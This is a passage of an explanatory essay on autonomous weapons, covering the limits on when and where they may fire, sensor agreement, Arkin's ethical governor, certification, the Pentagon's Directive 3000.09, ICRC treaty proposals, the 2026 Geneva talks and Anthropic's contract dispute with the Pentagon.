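The main practical objection to approving each shot is that some targets arrive too quickly. A jet drone may cross the range of Ukraine's turret in 4.5 seconds, which is less time than participants had to identify an aircraft in the easy laboratory task. If six drones arrived at once, an operator would have under a second for each. Requiring approval in such a case would either let drones through or lead operators to approve shots by reflex, without checking the targets.

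But approval is possible for many defensive weapons. Bullfrog's operator has about 14 seconds to approve a shot at a drone crossing the turret's range at 200 km/h. Better sensors can provide more time. A radar that picked up the jet drone 10 km away would give a crew 45 seconds to examine its track before the drone arrived. Anyone who says there is no time for approval should therefore have to show it for a particular weapon and target. Where there is too little time, people have to decide earlier, by choosing when and where to let the weapon fire.

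The objection that there is too little time for human approval is weak when the targets are people on a list. The men on Lavender's list did not have to be stopped within 4.5 seconds, unlike the threat to the power station, and by Abraham's account the army often waited for them to come home.

### A former Ranger's argument

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in well-organised airspace. But in close combat on the ground, he wants software to inform soldiers and never to make the decision to kill.

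In August 2009 a platoon leader and his men were 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

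This is awkward evidence for human judgement, because a person made the wrong decision even though several sources agreed. The sources may not have been independent, since men who have heard that the enemy is approaching tend to interpret movement as the enemy. Ramos says that software that combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. His experience therefore supports having people and machines check each other. It can't establish his stronger claim that AI will never be able to replace human judgement in this kind of fighting.

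Ramos makes a better case with the example of a child crouching beside a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Given the same image, a soldier and a classifier may be equally unable to tell which. But unlike a gun that can only score the image, the soldier can find out more by calling out, waiting or moving to see the child's hands.

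## Limits built into the weapon and its mission

When a weapon must fire too quickly for anyone to approve the shot, people can still decide in advance what it may attack, where and for how long. They can also add software that blocks some of its shots, and withdraw the weapon if it makes too many mistakes. Each limit prevents a different kind of error, but most also let some real attackers through.

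### Area, time and type of target

The number of mistaken attacks depends on how many harmless people a weapon examines as well as on how often it misjudges them:

expected mistaken attacks = harmless arrivals per square kilometre per hour × area × hours × false positive rate

Limits on area and time reduce the number of harmless people examined without any change to the classifier. A drone that may attack anywhere within 5 km of its launch point covers about 79 square kilometres. Confining it to a square 500 metres on each side would cut the expected number of mistaken attacks about 300-fold if harmless people were spread evenly. A time limit also makes the commander's information less likely to be out of date, because a check that a valley is empty is more reliable for the next half-hour than for the next week.

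The limit lets an enemy vehicle just outside the square escape. It fails if the map is wrong, if people move into the area after someone has checked it, or if jamming causes the drone to misjudge its position.

In January 2026, a small drone at a test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that the drone had relied on a map drawn by people. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), people also set the mission's parameters and pressed the start button, and a standby pilot never had to take over.

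Scaleout, which made the software, explains its method in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). That account names a different drone and different targets (missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles), so it may describe another flight at the same event. The software gives each detected object a class and a confidence score, ranks the detections by criteria that people can set for the mission, and steers the drone towards the highest-ranked one. If the software loses sight of the target, the drone flies to the target's last known position and resumes the pursuit once the software detects the target again with enough confidence.

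If every detection is wrong, the drone will still pick the highest-scoring one as its target unless a minimum score prevents it. It could also reach the target's last known position and mistake a similar vehicle that has just arrived for the target. Limiting attacks to a mapped area protects people from these errors only if the area contains nothing harmless. Neither account gives a false positive rate or mentions civilian vehicles on the range, so the test is good evidence that such a drone can find and hit a vehicle, but not that it would avoid hitting a civilian vehicle such as a bus.

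Limits on target type work best when few harmless objects share the target's signature. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, homes in on radar transmitters, and few civilians operate anything that transmits like an air-defence radar. But such limits do not protect people near the target. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that AI chose its final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) adds that the software had learned to identify propane tanks and that the wreckage contained no antenna. Restricting the drone to propane tanks did not protect the people sheltering nearby, and it allowed an attack on a petrol station, which is normally a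 civilian object.

Critics often object that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected people. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that this objection misunderstands the legal principle, which forbids both targeting civilians and attacking indiscriminately. Limits on where a weapon may operate give the reply some support, since even a crude classifier endangers no civilians in an area that has none, but they help much less when the weapon is used in a town.

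### Leaving doubtful cases undecided

A classifier can have a third output, "undecided", for cases with middling scores. In the sentry gun example, 100,000 people pass, 100 of them attackers. If the gun fires on its own only at scores of 95 or more, it shoots 60 attackers and one harmless person. The next table shows what happens if it also refers people with somewhat lower scores to a guard and ignores everyone else.

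| Scores referred to a guard | Attackers referred | Harmless people referred | Attackers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 95 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 80 to 95 | 30 | 8 | 10 |
| 60 to 95 | 38 | 99 | 2 |

A wider band catches more attackers but gives the guard more work, and most of the extra work concerns harmless people.

Engineers describe this trade-off by coverage, the share of cases that the software decides, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. With the widest band, coverage is 99.9%, but almost all of the decided cases are passers-by who look nothing like attackers. The software decides only 61 of the 198 cases that score 60 or more.

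If no guard is available, the gun must either fire or hold fire when the classifier is undecided. If it holds fire, it behaves exactly like a gun with a threshold of 95, which misses 40 attackers. Abstention is therefore useful only when another step can follow, such as a second look or a loudspeaker warning.

Abstention also does not prevent confident mistakes. The software that mistook Taki Allen's crisp packet for a gun reportedly gave it a 90% probability, so a rule that abstained only on scores below 90% would not have caught the mistake. Neural networks can give high scores to objects unlike anything in their training data. Engineers can add a separate test for unfamiliar inputs, but that test has its own errors and threshold.

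### Requiring two sensors to agree

A gun can also hold fire until two sensors both indicate a threat. The rate at which both are wrong about a harmless person is:

joint false positive rate = first sensor's false positive rate × share of its errors that the second sensor repeats

If two sensors each have a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the second repeats 1% of the first one's errors. Both then misidentify 0.01% of harmless people, or ten per 100,000. If the second sensor instead repeats 30% of the first one's errors, both misidentify 0.3%, or 300 per 100,000. A supplier who multiplied the two rates without checking for independence would understate the joint false positive rate thirtyfold.

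Requiring two sensors to agree before firing also causes more misses. If each sensor detects 90% of attackers and their misses are independent, they will agree on only 81%. A common compromise is to use three sensors and fire when any two agree. If each also has a 1% false positive rate and all errors are independent, this detects about 97% of attackers with a false positive rate of about 0.03%. The benefit is smaller if the sensors tend to make the same errors.

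Whether two sensors make the same error depends on its cause. A camera might mistake a tree for a person, but a radar that detects movement probably would not. A farmer carrying a rifle would match the threat pattern on both sensors, so the second will repeat nearly all of the first one's errors about armed farmers.

Testers can measure the overlap only by running both sensors on the same harmless cases. With 1,000 cases and a 1% error rate, the first sensor would make about ten errors, too few to tell whether the second repeats 10% or 50% of them. Testers also need to know what the gun does when fog blocks the camera's view. If it then relies on radar alone, the false positive rate returns to 1%.

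### Software that can only hold fire

Some designs let software block a shot but not start one. A person or another system must still initiate fire, so an error in the blocking software can block a shot at a lawful target but cannot select a new target.

Rifle sights such as SMASH, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, work partly in this way. The soldier picks a target, the sight locks onto it, and the soldier holds down the trigger. The rifle fires only when the sight calculates that the bullet will hit. This reduces stray shots, but the computer checks only the aim. If the soldier has mistaken a farmer for a fighter, the sight makes the bullet more likely to kill the farmer.

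Galliott and Scholz, two Australian researchers, propose using the same kind of block to protect people. Their "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, would prevent an attack when it recognised a protected symbol, a protected site or a signal of surrender. For example, a missile that a pilot has already launched could turn away if its camera detected a red cross on a roof. Galliott and Scholz argue that fears about speculative AI have distracted people from making existing weapons comply better with the law.

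MinAI is much easier to build than a weapon that judges who is hostile, because it looks for symbols that armies and aid organisations designed to be recognisable. But most civilians don't display one. If two of the nine harmless people shot at a threshold of 80 were a marked medic and a surrendering fighter, perfect MinAI would save those two but not the other seven. It would not have saved Zemari Ahmadi, whose white Corolla looked like any other. An enemy could also illegally paint red crosses on ammunition trucks, which would tempt commanders to switch the software off.

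Surrender is harder to recognise than a symbol. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) propose in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that testers check whether a recognition system can tell that someone is wounded, out of action or surrendering, and whether disguises or decoys defeat it.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow asks in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* what armed forces may do with a weapon that can't reliably recognise surrender. The answer depends partly on whether such a machine is more like a weapon or a platform that carries weapons, such as a tank. A tank's crew must spare a man who raises his hands, but nobody expects an artillery shell in flight to do so. A sentry gun that guards a field for months seems closer to the tank, because it has time to wait.

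### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, mentioned above as software to block unlawful shots, checks much more than symbols. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon itself:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack and passes on its sensor data.
2. The governor turns the data into statements, such as "the target is a combatant" or "this place is a cemetery".
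3. It compares the statements with prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It checks whether the mission's orders require the attack. If they don't, the robot may not fire, even though nothing prohibits it.
5. It estimates the harm to bystanders from each available weapon and aiming point. If no combination keeps that harm within the limit set for a target of this importance, the robot holds fire.

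Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in simulations. One was based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when American forces watching a Taliban funeral by drone held their fire because their rules protected cemeteries. The simulated robot also held its fire.

The main objection is that steps 3 to 5 rely on the statements from step 2, which come from a fallible classifier. Patriot's computer labelled the British Tornado an anti-radiation missile. A governor given this label would have had no rule against shooting down an incoming missile, and very probably would have had an order to do so. The risk of error also grows with the number of statements. If an attack is lawful only when three statements are all true, and each is independently 95% likely to be true, there is a 14% chance that at least one is false.

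A governor could require more certainty before it accepts a statement, but someone would still have to choose the threshold and check that the scores are calibrated. The governor is most useful when the label is right but the attack would still be wrong, as at the cemetery. Identifying a cemetery from a map is far more reliable than identifying a fighter from camera images. Engineers can also read the governor's rules afterwards to find out why it allowed a shot.

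### Certification and staged use

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks that "meaningful human control" is too vague, and that people under time pressure make too many mistakes for last-second control to mean much. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she proposes "meaningful human certification" at two levels. A senior person must certify that the target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it is. The weapon's makers and buyers must then prove in rigorous tests that it identifies that target better than people would in similar circumstances.

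Cummings uses the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade to distinguish the two levels. A guided bomb hit the coordinates it was given and killed three journalists, but the intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. Certifying the bomb's accuracy would not have helped, because people had chosen the wrong building. Cummings considers weapons such as the Tomahawk missile better than pilots for fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she judged machine vision too unreliable for moving targets, and her test would show whether it has improved enough since then.

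Nobody can certify a weapon as "better than people" until that phrase is defined. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises the assumption that reliability is a simple measure that is easy to derive. Patriot's 2003 record, for example, looks excellent when measured per flight but poor when measured per engagement. A certificate should therefore name the measure, the place and the software version. Scaleout's system can automatically send new models to whole swarms of drones, which would help when camouflage changes. But unless someone tests each update first, the drones would soon be running uncertified software.

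An army can introduce a weapon in stages to find problems missed during certification. A gun might first run disarmed, recording whom it would have shot. Next it could fire only with an operator's approval, and then on its own in a closed area at set hours. The army would move to the next stage only if recorded mistakes stayed below a limit fixed beforehand. This takes time, which an army under attack may not have. The army also has to repeat the stages each time it moves the gun.

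### Switching off and keeping records

A shutdown command limits how often a weapon repeats a mistake but rarely prevents the first one. According to Cummings, even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to act on a problem after seeing it. At its top rate of 850 rounds a minute, Bullfrog would fire about seven rounds in that time. Engineers can limit the damage further by making the gun lock after it fires on one target until someone rearms it, though a second attacker could then walk past.

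A gun can't be shut down by radio if the enemy jams the link. The safer design keeps the gun active only while it receives a permission signal. An enemy can then disarm it by jamming, which may be acceptable for a gun beside a village but not for one protecting a power station. Replacing the radio link with a cable would solve much of this problem for fixed guns.

A weapon can deactivate itself without a communications link. A 1996 treaty protocol requires that at most 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup, such as a battery that runs down, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days and up to ten could still work after 120 days. While they work, these mines are as indiscriminate as any others.

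Records help investigators find mistakes and trace their causes. A useful record of an engagement would include the sensor data from before and after the shot, the score, the threshold, the software version, the limits in force and the name of whoever switched the weapon on. Near misses should also be recorded, because they are more common than wrongful shootings. At a threshold of 80, the sentry gun shoots nine harmless people, and another 91 harmless people score between 60 and 80. Engineers could use images of those 91 to find out what gives harmless people high scores before the gun kills someone.

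Scaleout's drone stores its detections and sends them to a ground station whenever it has a link. A drone that explodes before the link returns destroys any detections it hasn't sent.

Conn and colleagues want developers to start keeping records long before a weapon is used. For each autonomous function, a database would list its purpose, programming methods and risks, and what people should watch for at each stage from design to deployment. After an accident, investigators could trace which decision went wrong and who made it, as they do after an aircraft crash. Conn and colleagues expect most of these databases to remain confidential, although a public one would list the general risks of each type of function.

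An army could then suspend a weapon when mistaken attacks pass a set limit. Suppose it suspends every gun with the same software after two mistakes in 100 engagements:

| True share of engagements that are mistakes | Mistakes the army recognises | Chance of suspension within 100 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 26% |
| 5% | All | 96% |
| 5% | One in ten | 9% |

The rule would work quite well if the army recognised every mistake, though it would sometimes suspend a gun whose true mistake rate was only 1%. If the army recognised only one mistake in ten, the rule would usually leave a bad gun in service. Independent investigators and a safe way for local people to report deaths could therefore matter more than the exact limit.

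### A gun at an ammunition depot

Suppose an army installs an automatic gun at a depot in farming country. In a year, 100,000 unarmed people, 1,000 harmless people with rifles and 20 attackers come within range. The gun's camera is supposed to detect people with rifles. It wrongly flags 1% of the unarmed people, and it flags all of the harmless people with rifles and 95% of the attackers.

The army adds four limits. First, the gun may fire only at people inside the fence, where 2% of the harmless people and 16 of the attackers go. Second, it is active only at night, when a quarter of those harmless people and 12 of the 16 attackers enter. Third, a radar must confirm the camera's detection before the gun can fire. The radar confirms 30% of the camera's misreadings, every detection of a harmless person who is carrying a rifle, and 95% of the camera's detections of attackers. Fourth, a loudspeaker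 tells intruders to stop and raise their hands, and the software blocks fire on anyone it recognises as doing so. This saves 60% of the remaining harmless people, but one attacker in ten also uses it to avoid being shot.

| Limits in force | Attackers shot | Unarmed people shot | Harmless people with rifles shot | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Inside the fence only | 15.2 | 20 | 20 | 28% |
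| Also at night only | 11.4 | 5 | 5 | 53% |
| Also radar agreement | 10.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 62% |
| Also warning and surrender check | 9.7 | 0.6 | 2 | 79% |

The limits reduce mistaken shots from 2,000 a year to 2.6, mostly because of the fence. Yet if a harmless person's death counts ten times as much as a missed attacker, using the gun still does more harm than leaving it switched off. The total weighted harm is about 36 with the gun on (26 from harmless people killed and 10 from attackers missed), compared with 20 with it off.

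The gun would run for less than five months on average if the army suspended it after its first mistake. An operator who rejected two-thirds of the remaining mistaken shots and none of the correct ones would bring the cost just below 20. Most of the people the operator would need to recognise are farmers and hunters who crossed the fence at night with real rifles and did not understand or obey the warning.

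## Laws and policies on automatic attack

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so only the general law of war would govern the gun at the ammunition depot. Armed forces, the Red Cross, governments and AI companies have written or proposed narrower rules. Two guns that fire without a person approving the shot illustrate how far these rules differ. One stands beside a power station and fires at attack drones. The other guards a field near a village and fires at people whom its software labels as armed intruders.

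### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and doesn't have to publish the result. No outside body checks the review. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy.

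A weapon fails legal review outright if nobody can direct it at a military target or limit its effects as the law requires. The drone gun would probably pass. The gun near the village might pass too, because it could operate lawfully in some places, such as a closed military zone with no civilians. The reviewers could attach conditions, but a commander would decide whether to put it beside a village, and would then be legally required to verify targets and presume civilian status when in doubt.

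Software makes these reviews harder because retraining a classifier changes its error rates, whereas a rifle stays the same after it passes. France and the United States both listed the review of modified weapons among the questions still unsettled in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. An army might wait weeks to correct a gun that was shooting at the wrong drones if every update needed a full review, but if no update needed one, it could modify the gun to shoot people as well without any legal review.

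### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised on January 25, 2023. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026 still cited the 2023 version. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a person need not approve each shot. A commander who decides where to put a gun, when to switch it on and what it may shoot at could therefore satisfy the requirement.

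The directive is more demanding about testing, which must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request instructions from an operator. Designers must also keep the chance of unintended attacks low. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so two testers could disagree about whether 30,000 error-free trials are enough.

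Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Whether a gun needs these reviews depends on what it shoots and what its operator does:

| The operator's role | Gun that shoots drones attacking a staffed base | Gun that shoots people |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each shot | Exempt | Exempt |
| Supervises and can stop the gun | Exempt | Two senior reviews |
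| Only switches it on | Two senior reviews | Two senior reviews |

The two guns differ most clearly in the middle row. The exemption for supervised weapons covers the defence of staffed sites and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but only when the weapons fire at equipment. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

The directive bans none of these six arrangements. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent, and the Pentagon can rewrite the whole policy without asking Congress.

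### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, partly because it sees armed forces loosening the limits on where and against what they use them. The ICRC (2026) wants to ban only some of these weapons. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), it would ban those whose effects the user can't predict and those that target people, and restrict the rest.

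The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Under this rule, the gun near the village would be illegal whatever its error rate.

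The ICRC gives three reasons. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering fighters. It also expects police forces to adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Finally, it fears that armed groups and criminals will get the weapons. Better classifiers could weaken the first reason, but they would not reduce the risk of armed groups and criminals getting the weapons and might increase it.

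Whether the ban covers a weapon depends on what triggers it, not on whether it kills people. A missile that recognises tanks kills the crew, but the ban doesn't cover it because its target profile describes a tank. A manufacturer might argue that the ban doesn't cover a gun that reacts to rifles either, but this would probably fail because a profile of a rifle held at shoulder height in practice describes a person.

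For weapons that remain legal, the ICRC would limit targets to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. This excludes objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The rule would also forbid sending a drone to look for propane tanks, like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

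The drone gun could still fire automatically at Shaheds, which have no civilian use. Small quadcopters are harder to classify because soldiers in Ukraine fix grenades to models sold in shops, and such a drone is arguably military only by use. A strict reading of the rule would therefore stop the gun from firing automatically at one of the most common threats at the front. Negotiators would have to decide whether a grenade changes what the drone is, and engineers would then have to build a detector that can recognise the grenade.

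The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. A July 2026 draft that the ICRC supported would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit, and would require targeting to be "adequately" predictable and reliable. Years of test results might show that the drone gun meets that standard, even if engineers could not explain each score. But the draft also called for explainability, which, read strictly, could rule out most modern image detectors.

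### Two more years of drafting in Geneva

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called machines' targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross" and asked for a treaty by 2026, as *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* recounts. The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/57 asked the convention's members to finish a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

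A group of government experts agreed on those elements on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to its chair, the elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirm that the law of war applies, require control and human judgement, and list measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. The description took years to agree on. In the December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), it covered a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The word "identify" arguably leaves out a pressure-plate mine, which only reacts to weight.

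States made concessions to reach consensus. Brazil complained that the final text had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and that it did not recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba also objected to the loss of explainability and ethical considerations. Austria blamed a few delegations for introducing fundamental changes at the last minute. Turkey stated, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing session, that the elements create no new legal obligations. The July draft did not ban targeting people, and nothing in the governments' September statements suggests that anyone added such a ban. The elements therefore probably do not change the law that applies to the gun near the village.

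At the September meeting, governments also said what they wanted next:

| Government | Preferred next step |
|---|---|
| United States | Probably several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| Russia | More discussion in the same forum, with no new bans, and each state free to choose its own form of human control |
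| Britain | A new mandate that builds on the elements and keeps the consensus |
| France | A new mandate, possibly to negotiate, with bans on some systems and regulation of others |
| Germany | Deeper work towards a "meaningful instrument" |
| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol, concluded as soon as possible |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments |
| Brazil | Negotiations on a binding protocol, and no further talks without that aim |

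European states agreed on the forum but disagreed about how strongly to press for restrictions. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and expected the weapons to reduce harm. India wanted to avoid stigmatising new technology.

The members met again in Geneva for a review conference that ended early on November 21. Nearly 100 countries wanted negotiations on a binding ban on weapons that kill without a final human order. The United States was among those that opposed a mandate to negotiate one, according to a Swissinfo report quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The members agreed instead to begin drafting what the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called "an instrument aimed at regulating the use" of these weapons. Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les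 robots* (2026) reported that the drafting will take two years and that a legally binding agreement is out of reach for now. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments can work on the text without first settling its legal force.

The Swiss ministry called this a significant step forward, and campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions seem fair. The experts' mandate has changed from formulating elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself, but the states that objected to a binding treaty in November can object again in 2028. Three days after the conference, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

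Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 130 countries, a majority, in favour of a treaty by August, of which more than 70 were ready to negotiate on the experts' text. Halfway through the review conference it counted 98, according to the headline of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The lower count probably doesn't mean that support had fallen, since the larger one includes every country that had ever backed a treaty, in any forum.

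These countries could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. Singapore warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states able to build such weapons didn't join. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also argued against moving them to another forum. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, thinks the argument over whether to have a treaty has held up regulation. Switzerland's mixture of binding and political rules would be one way to avoid that argument. Governments might, for example, make the ban on unpredictable weapons binding and start with a political commitment on testing.

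### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies can also limit military use of their models through their sales terms. These limits have mostly loosened. In January 2024, OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses, and in February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but excluded their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

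In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded terms that would allow all lawful uses of Anthropic's AI models. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a statement on February 26. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability, and supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine.

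The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. It said Anthropic's restrictions could jeopardise military operations.

Neither side said it wanted the weapon, so they mostly disagreed about who could change the rule. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 on its own, but changing a contract takes both parties, which is why the clause mattered to Anthropic and why the Pentagon objected to it. The Pentagon's argument is good against a company that tries to set defence policy, but weaker against a supplier that says its product doesn't work well enough for a particular job, which suppliers ought to say.

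On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Its published terms bar the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the limit would change if the policy did.

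Anthropic sued in March. On March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, so the company remained shut out of Pentagon contracts, though other agencies could keep using Claude. Both rulings were provisional, and neither decided whether a supplier may hold the military to such terms.

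Anthropic's clause would have little effect on either gun. A turret needs a small, specialised image detector, which an arms manufacturer can train without help from a leading AI company. Limits like Anthropic's matter more for software that plans missions, sorts intelligence or directs many drones at once.

### Objections to a perfect classifier

Many critics would want to ban the gun near the village even if it never made a mistake, shooting only armed intruders and recognising every surrender. Few of them would object to a perfect gun that shot only drones.

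Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a human should decide each time whether to use force, because a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision, "even if it may be more accurate than humans". An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". On this view, an automatic attack treats the person it kills as a thing, even if the classifier identified that person correctly.

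Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that the machine decides nothing. It carries out a rule, such as firing when a camera image has a more than 95% probability of matching a stored one, and the people who set the rule have decided to kill whoever fits it. The ICRC objects that these people don't choose the specific target. Heller replies that armies have accepted this for decades. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, goes after any submarine in range, and soldiers fire barrages into areas where they can't see anyone.

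This argument works well against the claim that a general rule is wrong because it is general. It is less persuasive against the objection from dignity, since someone who objects to machines classifying people may see nothing wrong with a torpedo that classifies submarines. The barrage may itself be hard to defend.

Other critics say that killing is ethical only if the killer can suffer for it or risks dying too. Heller points out that soldiers in a firefight mostly think about surviving and that some drone pilots have described killing as being like a video game, while whoever switches on an autonomous weapon may feel the burden afterwards. If killing were ethical only when the killer risked death, most modern warfare would be unethical, including high-altitude bombing. He thinks such objections rest on a romantic, outdated picture of war as face-to-face combat.

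One version of the dignity argument applies at any distance, because a soldier can decline to shoot a lawful target. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, held his fire because an enemy soldier was running half-dressed, holding up his trousers. An automatic weapon that made no errors would have shot the man. Heller replies that the law does not require compassion, and that stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good. He may well be right about the overall balance of harm, but such a weapon would still kill people like the man Orwell spared.

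Anyone who agrees with Heyns also has to accept some extra deaths if machines become more accurate than soldiers. In the earlier comparison, where the machine's error rate was half the soldiers', keeping the soldiers would result in five more innocent deaths for every 10,000 harmless people examined, which seems hard to justify to those five people.

The second objection is that there may be no one to hold criminally responsible for an unlawful attack. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, which a gun doesn't have, and its programmer and commander may not have foreseen what it would do. A perfect classifier would not remove the problem, because the gun could still hit a child standing behind its target, or a technician could install the wrong map. Heller considers the problem greatly overstated, and sees no significant difference between soldiers and autonomous weapons in criminal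 responsibility.

Past human mistakes partly support him. Nobody was convicted over the Kabul strike or the two Patriot accidents, because an honest mistake is not normally a war crime. A state also remains responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever weapon they use. But investigators could ask the Patriot crews what they had seen and believed. An officer who switched on a gun three weeks before it killed someone could tell them very little. Records would help, but Mexico regretted that the September text lacked firmer rules on traceability. France listed accountability in practice among the subjects that experts still have to discuss.

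Heller is most persuaded by a different objection, that democracies may go to war more readily if machines replace soldiers and fewer soldiers die. A perfect classifier would make this worse, because the prospect of civilian deaths also holds governments back. He replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, so the objection applies to modern warfare in general. That is true, but a government worried about this could still reasonably decide not to make going to war even easier.

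### The military case against a ban

Armed forces want autonomous weapons for their speed and precision and because they keep soldiers out of danger. Speed matters most for the drone gun. Some supporters of a treaty describe the one they want as a ban on every weapon that fires without a final human order. The argument from speed counts against that ban but not against the ICRC's proposal, which would leave the drone gun legal.

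Jamming is a better argument for allowing automatic attack by drones than by guns. A drone that needs approval for each strike can't attack once the enemy cuts its radio link, and both sides in Ukraine jam each other constantly. Limiting automatic drones to tanks and other military equipment, as the ICRC proposes, would keep much of their usefulness, but armies could no longer use them against infantry.

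Russia and Heller argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians, and Heller expects them eventually to comply with the law better than soldiers ever have. If he is right, a permanent ban would lead to more civilian deaths. No one has yet run a fair test of this claim for weapons that target people. A treaty could allow for the possibility that he is right by requiring its members to review the ban regularly, for example every ten years.

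Enforcing a ban is a more serious difficulty, because an inspector could not tell by looking at a turret like Bullfrog whether its owner had removed the need for an operator's approval, and an army could remove it overnight. States that obeyed a ban might then face an enemy that did not. Investigators can sometimes find evidence afterwards, such as the missing antenna in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage, but a gun wired to a command post would leave no such clue.

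The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning landmines, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Most members stayed, including many that had once used mines. A ban on guns that automatically fire on people might likewise hold in most of the world but be weakest along the borders where armies most want the guns.

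The South Korean and Israeli border guns, as publicly described, still leave the decision to fire to an operator. An army with too few soldiers to staff a command centre would have the strongest reason to remove the operator, but it would also have the fewest people to find out whom the gun had shot.
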